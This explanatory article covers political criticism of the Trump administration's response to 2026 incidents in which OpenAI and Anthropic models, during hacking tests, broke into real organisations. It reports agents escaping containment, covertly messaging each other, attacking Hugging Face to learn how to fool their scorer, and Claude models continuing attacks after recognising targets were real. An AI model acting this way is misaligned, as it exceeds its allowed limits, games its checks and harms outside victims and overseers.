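# Criticism of the Trump administration's technology-industry ties after the AI agent hacking incidents of 2026

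## What happened in the summer of 2026, and what is the dispute about?

On 6 August 2026, Reuters published *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* (Rozen and Alper, 2026). It reported that Democrats and conservative supporters of President Donald Trump both blamed his ties to the technology industry for his administration's limited response to a series of computer break-ins. AI models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had carried out the break-ins while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. Nobody had told the models to attack these particular victims.

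OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. During the tests, the models worked as AI agents, which means they took many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the steps, so it can reach systems its makers never meant it to access.

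Reuters named two critics from each side. The two on the right were Steve Bannon, a conservative media figure and former Trump adviser, and Amy Kremer, an organiser who helped to put on the rally of 6 January 2021 that preceded the riot at the US Capitol. The two Democrats were Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Congressman Gregorio Casar of Texas. Rozen and Alper wrote of "a handful of voices", which is fair, since they cited no poll or party resolution to show that the agreement went beyond a few prominent people.

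The ties being criticized are political donations and government appointments. According to Reuters, technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 re-election effort and to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC aligned with him. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Trump also appointed people from the industry to government posts, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy at the White House and later became an outside adviser.

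No one in the dispute denies the break-ins, since the companies reported them. The dispute is over whether the government did too little in response and, if so, whether the donations and appointments are the reason. Sacks has long argued that rules would slow American companies in their race with Chinese competitors, and an administration that believed this might have held back even without donations. The White House said it was monitoring the situation. In June, before any of the incidents became public, the administration said it would ask companies to submit some models for voluntary government testing.

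The two companies also had different relationships with the White House. Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anyone who claims that "the industry" bought leniency therefore has to explain why one of the two companies at the centre of the dispute was on bad terms with the government.

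The break-ins took place between April and July, and the companies disclosed them in the second half of July. The political criticism came in August.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had found an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system that took many thousands of separate actions over a weekend, though the company did not know whose AI it was. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

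Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction at the end of the month. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most failed, but the few that worked were enough, because an agent can try another path within seconds of losing one. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the reconstruction also said the agent showed a kind of caution, since it issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

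During the investigation, Hugging Face's staff first tried using Anthropic's AI models to help read the attacker's log. The models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. The team finished the job with an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was awkward for a debate in which competition with China is a main argument against regulation.

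On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that measures how well a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, the company had left off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking.

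The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it was linked to an internal service from which the models could fetch software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and they broke in to look for it. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had focused on the narrow goal of solving the benchmark and gone to extreme lengths to achieve it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The article also predicts that the case will raise questions about liability and when companies must disclose such incidents.

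A week later OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other online services. It said the research model was an internal prototype that it had never planned to release and had now deactivated and locked away. This matters to the political dispute because the administration's June plan concerned tests done before a company releases a model to the public. The prototype did most of the damage, but a model that stays inside the company might never undergo such a test, however strict.

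### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the victims on 27 July and went public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total. The earliest incidents dated from April, three months before Anthropic noticed them. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions into their systems.

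All six runs used capture the flag, a common exercise in which the tester invents a scenario, hides secret information on another machine, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, had a live internet connection after a misunderstanding between the two companies. While searching for the fictional targets, the models found real ones and broke into them by basic means such as guessing weak passwords.

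What the models did next varied, and Anthropic's account is candid about it.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was assigned a fictional target company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic can read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a task. In all four runs the model eventually wrote there that the system was real, but it carried on.

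Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library of code that programmers use. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it collected there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be an actual attack on the real internet, and unacceptable. It then concluded that its environment was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, and never reconsidered.

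The third model, an unreleased Anthropic research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real and unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

### Where the two companies' failures differ

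Press reports tended to conflate the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the Claude models "broke out" of an isolated environment, although the same article describes the faulty set-up. Nothing in Anthropic's account supports the phrase. OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment by defeating a control that engineers had built to contain them, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake by the same people who had told them there was none.

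This matters for assigning blame. OpenAI's case concerns what a model can do even when a company has tried to contain it, and a simple checklist probably wouldn't have prevented it, because nobody knew about the flaw. Anthropic's case looks more like an ordinary industrial accident. Anthropic conceded that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs as they ran. An outside inspector with modest powers might have asked for both precautions.

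Anthropic classed its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the field's word for getting a model to act as its makers intend. It had an interest in that reading because, as Nolan noted, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings at valuations expected to top $1 trillion. The facts support the reading for most of the runs, but fit it badly for the four in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified in its reasoning as real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model took the real company to be part of the challenge, but Anthropic states this explicitly for only two of the four runs.

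Outside specialists were less interested in the distinction. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that it was encouraging to see Anthropic check its records and publish quickly, but worrying that the tests seemed to have had no live monitoring. He also asked who is responsible when an agent does harm outside its limits, which neither company answered in its statement. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press that anyone who gives an AI a goal and lets it choose the method should expect some results that satisfy the goal but aren't what they had in mind (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

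The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that a social network company, like Anthropic, had found that Irregular wrongly let a model reach the internet during tests. Irregular said that it had resolved the issues and was writing new standards for safe testing. The contractor's error had thus affected at least two AI developers, and they discovered it through their own investigations, which no regulator had required.

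### What the August investigations found

The critics Reuters quoted on 6 August were working from the July announcements. OpenAI staff had described more of the Hugging Face attack only the day before, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The detailed reports, which came out on 26 August, made the incident look larger than Reuters' phrase about a single agent that "went rogue" suggested.

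METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned tasks and others carried them out. Many had been given a test problem that was unintentionally impossible to solve.

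The investigators also revised the account of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had said that the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any problem within hours of making contact, days before the attack. Their reasoning showed that they held back because they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer and would fail them for cheating. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

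Many agents joined in even though they had recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. Confusion can explain most of Anthropic's runs, but it is hard to explain this whole affair that way. The agents were trying to get a higher score, by means that their makers had forbidden or had not thought to forbid, rather than pursuing hostile aims of their own. This is usually called reward hacking, and researchers have seen it in much weaker systems for a decade.

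The METR report describes its own limits. The investigators spent six days on the premises and looked mostly at a single week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information from the text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also say that some of their judgement calls in drafting were affected by a wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators. The counts of agents and messages are solid enough for the political argument, while the account of motive is a well-documented interpretation of what the agents wrote.

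OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) addresses when the company knew about the agents' behavior, a question METR had agreed not to examine. According to the report, agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not learn how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, which deleted the agents' messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

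No one at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an internal alarm followed on 19 July, evidence emerged on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and OpenAI admitted this publicly the next day. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

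People who want the government to supervise these tests probably have better evidence in the missed week than in the break-in. A company can say that nobody could have foreseen an unknown software flaw, but that is harder to say about agents its own staff had seen online in May. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that other developers' models, including ones anybody can download, would soon be able to do the same.

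### What came out later

More cases were already surfacing when the political criticism began. Around the start of August, CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reported, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's review had found further escapes from its test environments. In September, outside researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language coding forum from mid-May and made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI had known about this for weeks, and its explanation, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the episode resembled ones it had already shared. By mid-October, OpenAI had a public page listing 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that OpenAI had generally discovered or disclosed the cases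 only months after they happened.

The case with the largest political effect abroad was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent accessed non-public parts of a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 July, while The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) places it in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's general address. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this had taken "way too long", and announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. By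 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties.

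## How did the administration respond to the incidents?

The administration made its first official comment on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that the FBI declined to comment.

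On 29 July, a reporter for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Trump about the subject in the Oval Office. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room. "We're looking at controls," Trump said. Most of the rest of his answer, recorded in *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), argued against them. He said that the US led China by a lot, that China had virtually no controls, and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they fell to second place. He added "I know many of these people" and said he did not want to keep them from doing great work.

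Asked about controls, Trump spoke first and at greater length about the race with China as his reason for holding back, but he also cited his acquaintance with the people he would be controlling. That gives the critics some support, though a president who knows the executives may simply trust them. Trump did not name a control, an agency or a date.

OpenAI's Sam Altman was in Washington the same week. He told reporters he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators, but the main subject was his company's upcoming models. OpenAI was then pressing for the government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). No statute required that approval, but OpenAI wanted it because of a policy Trump had adopted seven weeks before the Hugging Face announcement.

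### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns defence against hackers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's computer systems and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which officials and companies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

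In the one section on frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) 60 days to produce a procedure and a classified test of how well a model can hack. A model that passes a threshold, also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

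The procedure is the voluntary framework. A developer who uses it goes through these steps:

1. While a model is still under development, the company asks the government whether the model counts as covered. Officials share their assessment "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises companies on AI, pointed out that the order sets no deadline for an answer and leaves a company little means of contesting one.
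2. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, which in practice means letting defenders look for weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.
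4. The company releases the model to the partners, and later to everybody else if it wishes.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe them as ending with the public release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out this difference, which gives officials an earlier look than most reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, reportedly cut from 90 in an earlier draft, and there is no minimum.

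Participation is voluntary under the order. A developer may decline to ask whether its model is covered or to hand it over, and may release it before officials have finished testing it. The order gives officials no power to demand a repair or stop a release if a test goes badly. The section's final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

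The text also does not cover how companies run their own tests, where the July incidents began. A developer could follow every step and still have run thousands of agents in a poorly contained test environment months earlier.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides non-partisan analysis to Congress, warned of a different kind of gap in a briefing on the order published on 9 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways a voluntary scheme might miss dangerous models: major developers could stay out, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. All of these concern models on their way to market. The briefing also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

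Voluntary testing wasn't new. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to their major models before and after release. In May the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. Under the order, the NSA now decides which models matter, using a secret measure.

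### How voluntary the reviews are

The clause against licensing does not limit the government's other powers. Wilson Sonsini observed that it does not mention export controls, which restrict the technology that may go to foreigners, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. Within weeks of the order, the administration did use export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw this happen have good reason to volunteer, and probably to want clear White House approval before a launch.

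Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported her view that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described it as a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without stated rules.

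Officials had a good deal of leverage over what companies sold and had used it, which complicates the charge that the administration left the industry alone. But they had used it on products, and the break-ins happened in laboratories.

### The unpublished review framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation, also without details.

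On 4 August, staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the White House's policy on computer security, presented the document to companies. Gao counted more than ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Various smaller companies also attended, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). However, a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of firms were in the room when the framework itself was discussed. Nolan also reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

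Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported that the White House had decided not to publish its AI framework. Officials still told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed further breaches in the same week.

The public knows about the framework's contents through people who heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that poses a "national security risk". It does not clearly define either term. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions, which makes the review more relevant to customers and less relevant to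 accidents during development.

One provision relevant to the break-ins requires the model to be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own, and noted that many earlier proposals had overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. The provision would apply only to models that companies chose to submit, and for at most 30 days.

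Government testing also carries the risk it is supposed to reduce. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, had counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its hacking evaluations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. As reported, the American rules on storage and logs control who can access a model, whereas the problem in the British tests was the models' own access to outside systems.

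### The exemption for open-weight models

The restriction to closed-source models excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. According to Axios, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) added in *SCOOP* that officials were considering including such models later.

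The exemption seems odd because developers cannot take back an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so review before release would seem more useful for open models than for closed ones. Nolan noted that the exemption also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A defender could reply that Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA, so reviewing open models would in practice burden only their American competitors.

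Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, took part in the 4 August meeting, and Huang had met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Neither Axios nor Mitchell reported that those conversations led to the exemption. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft had publicly argued against restricting open-weight models, saying that they widen competition and help defenders.

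Not all smaller and open-source laboratories welcomed the voluntary review. Some people saw an advantage for companies trying to catch up, which would face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with what amounts to government approval, and companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Semafor reported a worry that companies left out of the discussions might not opt in to a review they knew so little about. If that happened, secrecy would weaken the scheme, because it depends on companies volunteering.

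### The dispute over secrecy

Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing the world's most important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders can check compliance with voluntary rules if they are public, and officials can enforce mandatory rules even if they are secret, but when rules are both secret and voluntary, the public has to take the word of the companies and the White House that anything is happening.

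Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the job in a civilian agency, where people could question it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. He argued that it was a final agency decision and therefore an ordinary public record.

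Some critics feared too much government control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Thierer and McGuire could both support publishing the text, but they would want very different things in it. Opposition to the secrecy therefore doesn't show that critics agreed on tougher regulation.

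Officials said little in their own defence. One told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. That is correct under the order, which classifies the test and the threshold but neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication. Mitchell reported two further justifications: national security and the fact that the document will change as the technology does.

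The security argument for keeping the test secret is convincing. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA worries about. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing which office a company should call or who keeps the access logs. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The document's changing nature need not prevent its publication, since agencies regularly publish guidance and then revise it.

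The case for voluntary review is stronger than the case for secrecy. In the order's opening section, Trump credited American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents security and global leadership as a single aim. A president can direct agencies by executive order but cannot create a general licensing system without authorisation from Congress, which had not given it. A voluntary scheme could start within 60 days. The Congressional Research Service also saw a possible benefit in giving agencies time to find weaknesses before a release. Companies were already cooperating. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the debut of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a model built for security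 work.

None of this shows that voluntary review is enough. According to Gao, Anthropic wanted mandatory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models, so the administration was offering at least one of the two companies lighter oversight than that company had called for.

### No process for reporting incidents publicly

According to Axios' September *Scoop* on incident reporting, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The Hugging Face attack was such an incident, and it became public two weeks before the White House presented the final text.

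Industry had sent back changes to a draft of the framework, but officials did not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the final version, so companies were working largely from memory. Sources told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or which models were covered. A White House official replied that the administration was continuing to work with industry on putting the framework into practice.

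Congress, like the White House, had left the gap unfilled, passing no law that defined an AI incident or specified who should investigate one. Existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. Axios' finding does not establish whether the American framework has a similar confidential channel.

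A reporting duty could have applied to what OpenAI's staff saw in May, but Anthropic could not have reported its April intrusion before discovering it in July.

### Inquiries into the companies

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done. It is not publicly known whether an investigation followed. Rozen and Alper mention no federal inquiry into either company in their account of the government's response, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the FBI often does not disclose open cases.

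Latham & Watkins warned clients in June that Trump's instruction to prosecute AI-assisted hacking could increase the risk for companies using AI agents. But the instruction may be difficult to apply to these incidents, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent to access a computer without permission. People had set the tests, but the models picked the victims. A prosecutor would have to show that a person or company intended the unauthorized access, which is hard when the company learned of the attack afterwards.

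The inquiries that became public came from outside the administration. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Altman on 31 July. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation of OpenAI after a coalition of states sent the company a letter demanding transparency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, began a congressional inquiry, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

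### Whether "limited response" is fair

Reuters used the word "limited" on 6 August, and it accurately describes the administration's response to the break-ins. By then the administration had received a briefing, said it was monitoring events, and finished a framework that would have been due on 1 August even if no model had escaped. Trump had mentioned controls without specifying any. Officials had suggested that they might hold a public event and perhaps later extend the framework to open-weight models. They had announced no requirement for companies to isolate or monitor their agents during tests, and according to Gao they had not put any one official or department in charge of AI oversight.

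The administration had pulled two leading models from the market in June, which shows it was willing to act against an AI company. The word "inaction" in the Reuters headline therefore goes too far if it covers AI policy as a whole. The critics were also judging the administration only 16 days after OpenAI's announcement and a week after Anthropic's. Few governments write good rules that fast. Australia's plan for a regulator came about two months after OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

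The framework was already written, so publishing it would have taken little time. The White House still had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

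## What did Trump's conservative critics say?

Steve Bannon, who was chief strategist in Trump's first term, told Reuters that the White House's regulation of AI was inadequate for the threat to national security, and he blamed Silicon Valley. He said there was "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff", both in the White House and in "the national security apparatus". Bannon now hosts *War Room*, a political show popular with Trump's supporters.

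Bannon told Reuters that he opposes the administrative state, meaning the permanent agencies that write and enforce federal rules. But he said AI needed "at least a rudimentary framework of some sort of regulatory apparatus", because without one the companies would be in control. These positions are consistent if he distrusts the companies more than he distrusts government agencies.

Bannon's charge that companies are too close to officials at the national security agencies matters more in practice. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models are eligible for review, so if he is right, the reviewers have the same problem as the White House. But Reuters quoted no example from Bannon, and the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic shows that at least one leading company was not on comfortable terms with the military.

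Amy Kremer accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". In the remarks Reuters quoted, she and Bannon complained about access and blamed the companies and the people around Trump, but neither claimed that donations had bought a policy. In June Kremer had told AFP, in an article carried by The Standard, that she knew Trump's "heart and soul is with the American people". Their complaint is harder to check than one about money, because donations appear in public filings and a friendly relationship between a company and a White House aide usually doesn't.

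Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Bannon said that the event's wealthy donors were not buying influence (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*). By the end of that year, he was warning that Trump's push for fast, lightly regulated AI was a trap that would destroy his presidency, according to AlterNet's summary of an Axios report, *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). He also predicted that the "tech bros" would desert Trump.

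Conservatives were already familiar by then with the idea of a contest for influence over Trump. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, told Bannon on his show that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention on AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen led the coalition that wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it, according to *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026).

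### The Humans First letter

In May 2026, two months before anyone outside the companies knew about a break-in, Bannon and Kremer asked Trump to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. They made the request in a letter from Humans First, the conservative group that Kremer chairs. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* first reported the letter.

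Bannon and 60 others signed, and around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists some of the others:

- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for stronger safeguards
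- Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has pushed for AI regulation for years
- Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group
- Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a right-wing political committee
- Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico

Regional activists and more pastors made up the rest. None of the signers The Decoder names is a member of Congress.

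The signers asked Trump for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. They agreed that America should lead the world in AI but argued that no private company should have unchecked power to release an untested system. They also pointed out that some companies had openly discussed selling their best models to countries with different values. They compared powerful AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which already face government controls.

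Government approval was the most contentious part of the request. Testing lets officials learn what a model can do, while an approval requirement lets them block its release. Axios reported that even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. The order Trump signed on 2 June fell well short of requiring approval. Humans First welcomed the order anyway, but warned that the country could not rely on "Big Tech extremists" to do the right thing voluntarily.

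The July incidents supported the signers' claim that companies cannot police themselves, but the proposed remedy had the same gap as Trump's order. It covered models due for public release but not the companies' own tests.

Daniel Schiff, who studies AI policy at Purdue University, doubted that the letter by itself would change much. He told WCBM that the coalition behind it mattered more, because it had money, was working in the states and could talk to church groups.

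### Why these conservatives distrust the industry

Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes a passage in which the letter lists threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military. The break-ins are most relevant to this part of the argument.

When Kremer took over Humans First in April, she said that the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID now wanted the freedom to build dangerous AI. The complaint applies to Meta and Google, which own platforms that suspended Trump's accounts after the Capitol riot of January 2021. It applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not run social networks at the time. The grievance helps explain why some Trump supporters were suspicious when technology executives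 later befriended him.

She also told the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, that she was drawn to the issue by stories about chatbots manipulating children and cases of AI helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. She called it a family-first agenda that matched Trump's positions.

Conservative critics also worry about jobs, a concern Bannon had been raising for more than a year when he signed the letter. Trump has conceded that AI will have a large effect on the labour market, while his advisers say it will create "a lot" of new jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* contrasts this optimism with Humans First's fear that AI could eliminate livelihoods.

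Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, wrote that many religious Christians have a different objection, regarding AI as a kind of "false god" and reliance on it as close to idolatry. This may help explain why so many pastors signed a letter that was mostly about hacking and bioweapons.

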